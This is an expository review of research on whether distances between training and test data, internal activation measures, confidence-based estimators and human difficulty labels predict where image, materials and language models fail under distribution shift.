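On the CIFAR-10 versions, accuracy fell mostly linearly with this distance, at a rate that depended on the classifier. Networks trained with augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures, lost accuracy more slowly, though they still lost around 10%. Doubling the number of training pictures from the same region made almost no difference to a ResNet20, but training it on pictures from all the codes made it completely robust.

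Every test set here contained the same kinds of object from the same generator, so difficulty changed little apart from the shift. Friedman and Chowers point out that two pictures can have very different pixel values and still show similar objects, so a robust classifier should not get worse as this distance grows. The distance predicted failures because the classifiers relied on details that the task doesn't require. Its predictive value therefore depends on whether the shift changes something that models use, and weak models may use a great deal that is irrelevant to the right answer.

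The distance can rank test sets from easiest to hardest before anyone runs the model. But because the slopes differ, forecasting whether accuracy will fall by 10 or 20 points also requires estimating the slope from that model's results on other shifted pictures. Friedman and Chowers fitted their lines to results they already had, so they did not test such a forecast.

A single number can also combine shifts that need different remedies. Ye and colleagues estimated their diversity and correlation shifts with a separate network, trained to tell training images from test images, and found that most datasets have a lot of one kind and little of the other. They then tested methods meant to improve generalisation, and most beat standard training on at most one of the two groups of datasets. A user who knew only that a dataset was far away would therefore not know which method to try.

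### When nearly everything counts as far

The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation seems to offer a natural boundary between near and far inputs. A new case is an interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples, and an extrapolation if it lies outside. People commonly expect models to do well inside the hull and worse outside it.

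Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that this boundary is almost useless for images. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull of the existing ones unless their number exceeds roughly

2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions, this is about 11 trillion. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, and the training set has 50,000 pictures.

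Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, and a network's activations might place more test images inside the hull of the training images. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Using 10 randomly chosen activations out of 512, about 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull. The share dropped to 26% with 20 activations and 1% with 30. Image classifiers still label most ordinary test images correctly, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolation in this sense doesn't indicate how well a model generalises. Since nearly all test images fall outside the hull, being outside it can't distinguish the images a model gets wrong from those it gets right.

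Distance to the hull varies more than membership does. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that when the pixels of every CIFAR-10 picture are randomly shuffled, the test pictures still fall outside the hull of the training pictures, but much farther from it than the real test pictures are from theirs. Distance can therefore distinguish real photographs from noise. To predict failure, it would have to distinguish the photographs a network gets wrong from those it gets right, which is harder.

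### Materials that only looked unfamiliar

Scientists often use knowledge of their field to choose a test set that is far from the training data, for example by leaving out every material that contains a certain element. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) checked whether such tests are as hard as people think. They created more than 700 tests from three databases, each time removing materials with a particular element, group of elements or crystal symmetry from the training data and testing on those materials. The models mostly predicted formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its elements.

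Most of the tests were easy. When a single element was missing from the training data, a neural network called ALIGNN reached an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests, and XGBoost, a much simpler method that combines decision trees, did so in 68%. ALIGNN also exceeded 0.95 in every test that left out a space group, which is a type of crystal symmetry. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because a slight distortion can move a crystal from one symmetry class to another, so the training data still contain very similar structures.

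The failures were concentrated in a few nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. The amount of remaining training data did not explain this, since its rank correlation with performance was only −0.2. The researchers attributed the errors mainly to chemistry, because composition relates to energy very differently in these compounds than in other materials. Whether a model counted as failing also depended on the measure used. ALIGNN consistently overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds, which gave it a poor R², but its predictions correlated at 0.9 with the true values, so they could still help to rank materials.

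Li and colleagues therefore distinguish two meanings of OOD. A test set is statistically OOD if some attribute, such as the elements present, is distributed differently than in the training set. It is representationally OOD if its materials lie outside the region the training data cover when each material is described by many properties. To check for the second, they used a method called UMAP to reduce the descriptions to two-dimensional maps and measured how densely the training data surrounded each test material.

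For the neural networks, they used the assessed model's own activations, but for XGBoost they used fixed descriptions of composition and structure. When they left every material containing an element from the fifth period of the periodic table out of training, 93% of the test materials still lay within the region covered by the training data, which fits XGBoost's good performance on a test that sounds difficult. Average error tended to fall as the density of the training data rose, but some materials in dense regions had large errors and some in sparse regions had small ones.

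Two-dimensional maps can hide extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues used eight methods to reduce an artificial dataset to two dimensions. Every point in the dataset lay outside the hull of the others, but on all eight maps such points appeared to lie among the rest. UMAP was not one of the eight methods, but it also reduces many dimensions to two, so its maps may make test materials look better covered than they are. Li and colleagues drew their maps to explain results they already had, so the maps don't show how well density would predict failures on new materials.

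Another of their results is harder to explain with any distance between inputs. On one database, increasing the training set from about ten thousand materials without hydrogen to about a million made the error on hydrogen compounds five times larger. Adding training data can't move the nearest training example farther from a test case, so a nearest-neighbour distance would have predicted no change or an improvement. Instead, the model learned the patterns of hydrogen-free materials more firmly and applied them to hydrogen compounds, where they didn't hold.

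### Language models with known training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao and colleagues trained their own models on letter puzzles. They fixed the shift before testing by choosing which operations, and which combinations of them, would appear in training. They then scored the model's entire solution, including the intermediate steps, using edit distance and BLEU. Edit distance is the share of the text that would have to change to make it correct, and BLEU measures how many short sequences it shares with the correct text.

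| Test puzzles | Exactly right | Edit distance | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same combinations as in training | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| New combination of known operations | 0.01% | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| One known and one unknown operation | 0% | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Only unknown operations | 0% | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The order is what the researchers predicted, but accuracy had already collapsed at the smallest shift, so beyond that point the distance predicts only how wrong the solutions will be. The two largest shifts are also less informative than they look, because no learner could work out what an operation's name means if training never includes that operation. A new combination of known operations is a fairer test, because the training examples contain everything the model needs.

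A separate experiment on length helps distinguish distance from difficulty. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed to produce exact solutions for strings of three. Three letters are no harder than four, so difficulty can't explain this failure, though it might explain the one on the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi. The models tended to add or remove letters to match the length they were trained on.

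The distance in the paper's theory predicts failure less well than its ordering of the puzzles does. Zhao and colleagues define the discrepancy between training and test data as the total variation distance, which is 1 whenever the two have no examples in common. All three shifted rows of the table therefore have a distance of 1, so the measure doesn't distinguish them. The researchers also found that a model quickly learned an unseen combination when examples of that combination made up only about 0.015% of the additional training data. Adding that share of test examples to otherwise unrelated data lowers the distance from 1 to 0.99985, so performance can change greatly while the distance barely changes.

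Whether a distance predicts failure also depends on what counts as failure. In one experiment, the model was trained on two operations in one order and then tested on the reverse order. It never wrote the right steps, but its final answer was always right because these two operations give the same result in either order. A prediction that the model would fail would have been correct for the steps but wrong for the answers.

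These models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and learned only letter puzzles. Two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, showed similar trends after additional training on the puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that the brittleness may take subtler forms in ordinary language, where it is also harder to say what counts as a new combination.

Another way to control difficulty is to keep the test the same and change the training data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports scores for models trained on known collections of text, along with each test's unigram cross-entropy, the average number of bits per word needed to encode the test using the word frequencies of the training text. Lower values mean a closer match. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, a model with 3.36 billion parameters scored 73.65% after training on FineWeb-Edu (11.19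 bits) and 70.20% after training on DCLM (11.55 bits), so the closer collection gave the better score. A cruder measure, the share of the test's words that occur at least once in training, was 99.99% for both and could not have predicted any difference. This is only one pair of collections, and they differ in more than word frequencies. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational value, which might help with science questions for other reasons.

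Researchers can use dates to define a shift in advance, even for commercial models. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tested models on clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, including clues written after their training data ended. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, answered 67.0% of 529,939 older clues correctly, and Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 answered 96.0% of a sample of 300. Both did only slightly worse on the new clues. The models can't have seen these clues in training, but most of them are still about old history, books and geography. Publication date would probably predict more failures on questions about this year's news, because the answers depend on facts missing from the training data.

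When the training data are secret, researchers sometimes use a public collection as a substitute. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests models in many languages on polarity items, words like the English "ever" that usually need a negative or a question. It measures whether models prefer correct sentences containing these words to nearly identical incorrect ones, and compares the scores with each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Scores rose significantly with that share for the Aya, Llama and Qwen models, but not in the same way for Gemma and Apertus, whose developers report a more balanced mixture of languages in training. The archive is a reasonable substitute only for models trained on a similar mix of languages.

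## Do distances inside the model predict its failures better?

A distance between inputs is the same for every model, so it can't reflect which changes a particular network responds to. For this reason, it could not predict how quickly each of Friedman and Chowers' classifiers would lose accuracy. A distance computed from the network's activations or confidence might predict failures better, because it changes only when the network responds differently.

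In Dario and colleagues' runway experiment, the monitor that used the network's outputs raised fewer false alarms than the one that used only the image. The experiment tested only one small network on one task. Larger studies have since compared many internal measures across many kinds of shift.

### From photographs to clouds of points

To compute such a distance for an image classifier, we run two sets of photographs through it, one familiar and one new. We record the activations of a late layer for each photograph, usually the last one before the layer that scores the possible labels. In a ResNet-18 this gives 512 numbers per photograph, so each photograph becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space and each set becomes a cloud of points. We can then compare the two clouds in several ways.

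The simplest is to measure how far apart their centres are, as Lengyel and colleagues did with their dark photographs. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use this as their version of the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If μ_B is the average of the activations over the familiar set B and μ_T is the average over the new set T, then

MMD(B, T) = ‖μ_B − μ_T‖

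Other versions of MMD also compare the shapes of the clouds, using a function that scores how alike two points are.

The Fréchet distance takes account of how the points spread out as well as where they are centred. It treats each cloud as a Gaussian, and its usual formula is

Fréchet(B, T) = ‖μ_B − μ_T‖² + tr(Σ_B + Σ_T − 2(Σ_B Σ_T)^½)

Σ is the covariance matrix of a cloud, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With only one activation, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the averages are 10 and 13 and the standard deviations are 2 and 4, the Fréchet distance is 9 + 4 = 13. If both averages were 10, the MMD above would be 0, but the Fréchet distance would still be 4.

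A third option is to train a small classifier to tell the two clouds apart, as Ben-David and Blitzer's team did with product reviews. The distance, called A-proxy, is 2(1 − 2 × error), where error is the fraction of points the classifier gets wrong. It is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never makes a mistake.

Some measures, such as the Mahalanobis distance, give each photograph its own distance. A nearest-neighbour distance is the average distance from a photograph's activations to the most similar activations among the training photographs, so it requires no assumption about the shape of the cloud of training activations.

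The cheapest measure is the classifier's average confidence on a set. If the classifier were perfectly calibrated, meaning that its answers with 70% confidence were right 70% of the time and so on, this average would equal its accuracy. Most networks are overconfident, however, so Guillory and colleagues proposed using the difference of confidences, or DoC:

DoC(B, T) = average confidence on B − average confidence on T

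Suppose a classifier labels 80% of familiar photographs correctly but has an average confidence of 90% on them. On new photographs its average confidence is 70%. Using that confidence directly as the forecast would give an accuracy of 70%. The DoC, the drop in average confidence, is 20 points, and subtracting it from the known accuracy of 80% gives a forecast of 60%. The subtraction cancels the overconfidence as long as the classifier is overconfident by the same amount on both sets.

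### Fitted on one family of shifts, tested on another

A Fréchet distance of 13 isn't enough by itself to predict how much accuracy a network will lose. To convert distances into forecasts, Guillory and colleagues fitted a straight line relating each distance to the loss of accuracy, separately for each of 12 classifiers trained on ImageNet. They used labelled photographs artificially altered in 11 ways, including noise, fog, snow and JPEG compression, each at five strengths.

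They then tested the fitted lines on eight other artificial alterations, mostly types of blur, and on six natural test sets, which differ from ImageNet because of how people collected the images. The natural sets were three versions of ImageNet-V2, a set of video frames, a set of sketches, and a set of renditions such as cartoons and toys. To keep the test shifts different from those used for fitting, they used similar shifts either all for fitting or all for testing.

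The forecasts used no labels for individual test images, but when a test set contained only some of the ImageNet classes, the researchers compared it with familiar photographs of those classes alone. Someone using the method on unlabelled data would therefore need to know which classes to expect.

The table gives the mean absolute error of the forecasts in percentage points. The first two rows involve no fitted line.

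| Forecast based on | New artificial shifts | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming no loss of accuracy | 33 | 23 |
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| A-proxy | 5.2 | 33.5 |

On the new artificial shifts, the Fréchet distance and the DoC practically tied for best, and all the fitted measures in the table beat average confidence. On the natural shifts, the Fréchet distance's error tripled, and both it and MMD did worse than average confidence. A-proxy did worse than assuming no loss at all. The DoC did much better, and even without a fitted line its error was only 7.2 points.

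A measure can therefore predict failures well on shifts that weren't used to fit it and still be unreliable on a different family of shifts. This is also true of the DoC. When the researchers fitted the lines on the six natural sets and tested them on the artificial ones, the DoC's error was 7.0 points on the first group of alterations and 9.6 on the second, compared with 5.6 and 4.5 for the Fréchet distance. On the second group, the DoC was also less accurate than plain average confidence. The lines may be poorly fitted, since they rested on only six test sets per network, but the result is still a reason not to rank measures by a single experiment.

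Guillory and colleagues also compared forecasts with correlations calculated after the fact. Across all the networks and natural test sets, only the confidence measures correlated more strongly with the loss of accuracy than the measures based on a second classifier. Yet the second-classifier measures gave the worst forecasts. They explain that the correlation comes from a line fitted with every accuracy on the natural sets already known, whereas the forecasts used a line fitted to artificial shifts. A paper that reported only the correlation would have wrongly suggested that A-proxy was useful for forecasting.

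The opposite happened with the Fréchet distance and MMD. When the researchers plotted all 12 networks together, these distances seemed to have little relation to the loss of accuracy, but the relation was much stronger for a single ResNet-18. Activations have a different scale in each network, so a distance of 100 may be large in one and small in another. Each network therefore needed its own line, and people can't compare these distances between networks.

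A network's training can also disturb the relation between distance and failure. Three of the 12 classifiers were trained on photographs altered by the augmentation methods AugMix, DeepAugment or both. For the classifier trained with both, the DoC gave worse forecasts than average confidence did. The researchers think this may be because training had already made the classifier robust to artificial alterations, the kind they used to fit its line.

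Even in its best results, the DoC tended to overestimate accuracy on natural shifts, and its errors grew with the actual drop in accuracy. The largest error, 39 points, was on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong.

### Equal distances, unequal accuracy

The Fréchet distance can be nearly the same for test sets of very different difficulty, even under artificial shifts, which were its easiest test. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which contains artificially corrupted versions of the test pictures. Two of the corrupted sets had Fréchet distances of 223.36 and 224.04 from the training data, but the network classified 61.06% of the pictures in one correctly and 46.99% in the other. For MMD, they report distances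 of 87.63 and 88.35, with accuracies of 66.53% and 47.73%.

Any rule that gives nearly equal forecasts for nearly equal distances must be wrong about at least one set in each pair. A rule that forecasts the same accuracy for the two sets with similar Fréchet distances must miss one of them by at least seven points. The researchers picked these pairs to make a point, so the pairs show how large an error can be, not how large it usually is. They are compatible with the average error of about four points in Guillory and colleagues' experiment.

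The reason is that activations can change without affecting the answer. A network's last layer combines the activations into a score for each label, giving some combinations much more weight than others. A cloud of points may move a long way in a direction that hardly alters the scores, or a short way across the boundary between "cat" and "dog". The Fréchet distance adds up both kinds of movement without distinguishing them. The same problem arose with the city where buses replaced cars, but here it occurs inside the network. A distance computed from the activations excludes changes that don't affect the activations, but it still includes many that don't affect the answers.

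Xie and colleagues propose a dispersion score as an alternative to measuring distance from the training data. It groups the test pictures by the labels the network gives them, then measures how far the centre of each group lies from the centre of all the pictures. The groups move closer together when corruption makes the classes harder for the network to distinguish. The score doesn't require the training data, so it can be used on models whose developers keep those data secret. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures it had an R² of 0.972 with accuracy. The researchers had also expected each group to be tighter when accuracy was higher, but tightness did not track accuracy.

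### Using distance to check confidence

Distances between activations have worked better as a supplement to confidence than as a replacement for it. Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses familiar pictures to set a confidence cut-off. If the classifier gets 10% of familiar pictures wrong, the cut-off is set so that 10% of familiar pictures fall below it. If 25% of the new pictures fall below that cut-off, the forecast accuracy is 75%.

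This fails when a network is confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data. A network trained on handwritten digits learns boundaries between the digits, and those boundaries extend into regions of the activation space where no handwritten digit fell. A photograph of a house number may land in such a region, far on the "7" side of the boundaries between 7 and the other digits, and the network will label it a 7 with high confidence.

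Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, added a second check to catch these cases. For each new picture, they calculate the average distance between its activations and those of its 25 nearest neighbours in the training data. They do the same for pictures of the familiar kind that the network did not train on, and set a distance limit that 99% of these fall within. A new picture counts as correctly classified only if it passes both the confidence cut-off and the distance limit. The best version sets a separate limit for each predicted class.

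The rule treats every picture beyond the limit as an error, but it isn't failure-defined, because familiar data alone determine the limit.

The researchers tested the distance check on 13 image classification tasks, with between 18 and 259 networks per task. Adding it to ATC reduced the forecast error by a median of 30% across tasks. The largest improvement was on house numbers, where ATC's forecasts for networks trained on handwritten digits were off by 50 points on average without the check and 16 with it. On ImageNet sketches, the error fell from 6.1 to 3.3 points. The check also improved a different method, which trains two copies of a network and uses how often they agree as its forecast of accuracy. Nearest-neighbour distances generally worked better than Mahalanobis distances.

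On photographs from wildlife cameras, however, the check raised the error from 7.2 to 9.1 points. The familiar pictures used to set the limit did not include every species, so the limit was unsuitable for some species. On PACS, where networks trained on photographs had to classify paintings, cartoons and sketches, the check cut ATC's error from 46 to 26 points, but another method had an error of 13. Roschewitz and Glocker note that under such a large shift their rule can reject many pictures the network gets right. They think underestimating accuracy is the safer mistake, because it prompts someone to inspect the system.

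A nearest-neighbour distance has also worked for a task other than classification. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studies models that predict how strongly neurons in a macaque's visual cortex respond to a picture. Each model combines activations from an existing image network, using weights fitted to recordings from the neurons. The recordings came from seven monkeys, which saw 8,233 different pictures over 109 sessions.

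For each session, the researchers created 15 shifts by holding out pictures with high, low or middling values of five properties, such as contrast and hue. The models' predictions became much worse, and in the worst case they kept only a fifth of their usual performance. To measure the distance for each shift, the researchers took the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) from each test picture to the closest training picture, then averaged over the test pictures. As expected, performance tended to fall as this distance grew, with a rank correlation of −0.45. The distance predicted performance better than either MMD or a measure based on a second classifier, but it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how the results ranked.

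That study is not an entirely direct test of model-relative distances, because the distances came from a ResNet, while Madan and colleagues built their models on eight different networks. For some of those models, the ResNet would be a reference model. The researchers also used the same results to compare the three distances and to report the best one's correlation. The nearest-neighbour distance's success is plausible, since it also did well in Roschewitz and Glocker's experiments, but a test on new recordings would be stronger evidence.

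### More datasets and more models

By 2025 researchers had many methods for forecasting accuracy without labels, but they had tested most of them on only a few datasets, often with artificial corruptions. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The datasets include satellite images from new regions, tissue samples from new hospitals, and online comments about different groups of people.

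Their test measures something different from Guillory and colleagues' experiment. For each dataset, they took a set of models and computed the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' actual accuracies. A high correlation means that the method can pick out the best models for that dataset. It doesn't show whether the method can forecast how much accuracy one model will lose from one dataset to the next. A method may do one well but not the other, because a score that tracks changes in one network's accuracy may be on a different scale in another network.

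The table gives some of the correlations. The last column shows how many of the ten methods have a correlation above 0.7, the level that Yu and colleagues count as effective.

| Dataset | What changes | DoC | ATC | Dispersion score | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.884 | 0.951 | 0.903 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.742 | 0.970 | 0.802 | 9 |
| STL-10 | How people collected the pictures | 0.003 | 0.718 | 0.419 | 4 |
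| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.341 | 0.669 | 0.273 | 0 |
| CelebA | Sex of the people shown | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.602 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Sex and race of the patients | −0.752 | 0.052 | 0.782 | 1 |

Nearly every method works on CIFAR-10-C, the kind of dataset researchers had most often tested them on. The DoC passes the 0.7 mark on only 5 of the 29 datasets and has a negative correlation on 7. Someone who used it to choose a model for CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, would tend to choose a bad one. The dispersion score is the only effective method on CheXpert, but it passes on only 7 datasets, and its correlation on the online comments is −0.850. ATC and a method based on agreement between models are more dependable, passing on 19 and 20 datasets respectively, but each still fails on about a third.

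The size of the shift doesn't explain which datasets are hard. NICO++ changes the backgrounds drastically, for example from grass to water, yet nine methods work on it. Yu and colleagues suggest the methods work because the change mainly affects the inputs and leaves the relation between inputs and answers unchanged. On CelebA and CheXpert, a cue that usually goes with the right answer in training goes with the wrong one in the test.

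ODP-Bench doesn't include the Fréchet distance or MMD, so it can't show whether they would rank models better. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) did use the Fréchet distance in *Detecting the Machine*, a more recent study of software that tries to recognise text written by AI. They trained five detectors on answers to questions, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, then tested them on answers from five other language models with between about 1 and 13 billion parameters. They expected a detector to lose more accuracy on a model whose writing was farther from ChatGPT's, but found a relation in the opposite direction.

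They used activations from the last hidden layer of one of the detectors, DeBERTa, to measure how far each model's answers were from ChatGPT's by KL-divergence, Wasserstein distance and Fréchet distance. They then correlated each distance with the fall in AUROC on two collections of questions. All six correlations were negative, from −0.298 to −0.443, so AUROC tended to fall less on the more distant models. Answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B were among the closest to ChatGPT's, with a Fréchet distance of 0.465, yet the DistilBERT detector's AUROC fell by 0.085 on them. It fell by only 0.009 on answers from Llama-2-13B, which were farther away at 0.676.

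The evidence for a reversed relation is weak. Only one of the six correlations is statistically significant, and it would not be after correcting for six tests. The Fréchet distance in this study is the square of the Wasserstein distance, so two of the three distances always give the same order. There are only five source models, so the same distances are reused for every detector. The distances come from DeBERTa, so they are relative to the model being tested only when DeBERTa is the detector. On the main collection of questions, DeBERTa did slightly better on the other models' answers than on ChatGPT's, so there was no loss for its distances to predict.

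Still, there is no sign of the expected relation, perhaps because distance from ChatGPT is the wrong thing to measure. A detector has to separate machine writing from human writing, so a model whose answers move away from ChatGPT's towards human ones will be harder to detect, but one whose answers move the other way may be easier. Distance has no direction, so it can be the same in both cases. Baidya and colleagues suggest that the closest models caused the most confusion.

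None of these studies compared internal measures with a distance computed from pixels or words alone, so they don show how much better the internal ones are. They show that distances between activations alone don't reliably predict failures once the type of shift changes. Confidence is usually a better starting point, and a nearest-neighbour distance can correct some of its worst errors.

### Changes the network doesn't register

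Measures computed from activations or confidence can miss differences that distances between inputs capture. Training a network to tell classes apart doesn't reward it for learning features that don't help it do so. If a new case differs from the training data only in a feature the network hasn't learned, its activations will be the same as those of a familiar case.

Suppose a network learns to sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous in a region where shape alone separates them. It learns to ignore cap colour. In a second region, the edible species has a yellow cap instead of a brown one. The activations don't change, every internal distance is 0, and the network classifies the mushrooms correctly. In a third region, a poisonous species has the same shape as the edible one but a red cap. The activations, distances and confidence are again the same, but the network now classifies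 a poisonous mushroom as edible. In Guérin and colleagues' terms, the yellow mushrooms are inside the model's scope and the red ones are outside it, but nothing in the late layers distinguishes them.

The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had this problem with dogs, which it couldn't separate from cats. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* examines how far the problem extends to larger networks. The researchers recorded the activations of ImageNet-trained networks for pictures of familiar and new classes. They trained a simple classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell the two apart using labelled examples of both. Real detectors don't have such examples in advance, so the oracle's performance shows roughly how much information the activations contain about whether a class is new. Even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate familiar classes from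 those in ImageNet-OOD, a collection of new classes designed to be difficult. With DINOv2, a much larger network pretrained on pictures from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC was still below 0.95.

Real detectors do considerably worse than the oracle, partly because most directions in which activations vary are irrelevant to any particular new class. The researchers found that limiting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar pictures, and the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others. As with the lines fitted to artificial shifts, tuning the distance to one type of unfamiliar data didn't make it reliable on another.

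These experiments test how well unfamiliar pictures can be detected, not how well accuracy can be predicted. But when a picture belongs to a new class, the model's label for it is wrong, so a detector that misses the picture also misses an error.

Confidence doesn't solve the problem, because the network calculates it from the same activations. In the paper's tests of 14 networks, detectors based on output scores, with cut-offs set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Pictures of striped textures, for instance, received about as much confidence as familiar photographs. Low confidence can also mislead, because many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, and a network may give low confidence to such a picture even though it comes from the same source as the training data.

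This blindness can arise with an ordinary training set such as CelebA, a collection of face photographs. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, networks classify whether a person has blond hair. Most of the blond people in the training photographs are women, so the networks learn to use signs of a person's sex as a cue for hair colour. The test set consists of blond men, and the networks tend to answer "not blond" with high confidence. The cue no longer works on these photographs, but the networks process them as ordinary photographs of men.

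To test whether small groups are generally hard to forecast, the researchers split PACS by category, so that each group contained one kind of object but no misleading cue. The five methods worked about as well as usual, which supports their view that the misleading cue, rather than the narrowness of the test set, causes the failure on CelebA.

A distance between inputs could fill part of this gap, because comparing the photographs would detect the new cap colours in both regions. But it would give the same warning for the harmless yellow mushrooms as for the poisonous red ones. To tell which warning to act on, someone would have to identify some of the mushrooms in each region and check the network's answers.

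## Do difficulty labels given by people or rubrics predict where models fail?

Yauney and colleagues' model failed to tell whether forum posts were written before or after noon. Most people could have predicted this failure, because they can't do the task either, but no measure of distance between texts could have. Difficulty labels use this kind of human knowledge. A label applies to the whole task, so it can reflect what a question asks as well as the words it contains.

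### Hard but familiar, easy but unfamiliar

The Sally–Anne test from psychology is hard but familiar. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, suggest that the test may reach level 4 on their scale of 0 to 5 for reasoning about other minds. But many textbooks and web pages discuss it, so a language model has probably read the answer many times. Counting the vowels in a made-up word, by contrast, is easy enough for a child, but the word appears nowhere in the training data.

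The effects of difficulty and rarity are hard to separate in practice, because difficult material also tends to be rare. Fewer people write about graduate chemistry than about adding fractions, so if a model does worse on the chemistry, the cause might be that it is harder or that the model has seen less of it.

The studies below use these labels, among others:

| Label | What it records | Range |
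|---|---|---|
| School grade | The education a person would typically need to answer | 3rd to 8th grade, or high school against college |
| Expert rating | How difficult an expert considers the question | 1 to 3 |
| Cognitive skill | The most complex skill required, from remembering to evaluating | 1 to 5 |
| Reasoning steps | The number of steps in a person's solution | Up to 11 |
| Completion time | How long a skilled person takes | 1 second to 30 hours |
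| Demand profile | How much the item demands of each of 18 kinds | 0 to 5 for each |

People can set all of these before anyone runs the model being assessed, so none of them is failure-defined.

### Easy examples and hard questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared seven measures of difficulty using Llama-2-70b, an open language model from 2023. They tested it on collections of school science questions, high-school and college questions in science, mathematics and computing, trivia that requires combining facts, and mathematical word problems. Six of the measures were human: the first four in the table, question length and answer length. Not every collection had all six. The seventh, based on reference models, was the probability that four smaller language models gave to the correct answer.

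The model's accuracy fell as difficulty rose on every measure, including the one from the smaller models, except for answer length on the high-school and college questions. But the hardest questions on one measure were often not the hardest on another, and Hase and colleagues describe the rank correlations between the measures as fairly low.

They conclude that each measure captures a different aspect of difficulty. This is plausible, but it leaves room for post hoc explanation. Someone who sees a model fail on a third-grade question can always point out that the question was long or the solution took five steps. Preventing this requires choosing which label to use before seeing the result.

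Hase and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model can learn from easy questions how to answer hard ones. They gave the model eight or ten solved examples in its prompt, either all easy or all hard, and tested it on hard questions. They then calculated

supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions when given easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If accuracy is 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 8 of the 10 points, or 80% of the gap.

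In six comparisons, easy examples recovered between 72% and 100% of the gap. The evidence is strongest for the school science questions, where the estimate for grade level was 96%, give or take 10 percentage points. For the trivia it was 72%, give or take 93 points, so easy examples may not have helped at all. On college questions, recovery was lower when the difference in difficulty was larger, falling from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade examples.

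This experiment separates a question's difficulty from its distance from the examples given to the model. Accuracy fell when the test questions became harder, but changed much less when the test questions stayed hard and the examples became easier. So the model's failures on hard questions weren't mainly due to those questions differing from its examples. The hard questions may still have been far from its pretraining data, where Hase and colleagues think it acquired the knowledge that the examples bring out. The researchers couldn't check whether the test questions were in that data.

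### How long a task takes a person

School grades don't apply to most work outside school, but people can time almost any task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used 170 tasks, mostly in software. The tasks range from recognising a type of file by its name, which takes three seconds, to making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster, which takes about eight hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the times for 21 others. They then ran models released between 2019 and 2025 about eight times on each task.

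Success rates averaged over all the models fell as tasks got longer, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation. This relation is strong partly because averaging removes much of what is peculiar to any one model. The tasks also cover a very wide range, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would put a three-second choice below an eight-hour project. Predicting which of two one-hour tasks a given model will fail is much harder, and Kwa and colleagues report that tasks with the same human time vary widely in how hard they are for models.

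For each model, they fitted the curve

p(success) = σ( β · (log h − log t) )

Here t is the average time people took on the task, counting only successful attempts. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 for an input of 0. The model therefore succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is called its 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With a factor of five, the curve gives o3 an 80% chance of success on a 22-minute task and a 20% chance on one that takes a person about nine hours.

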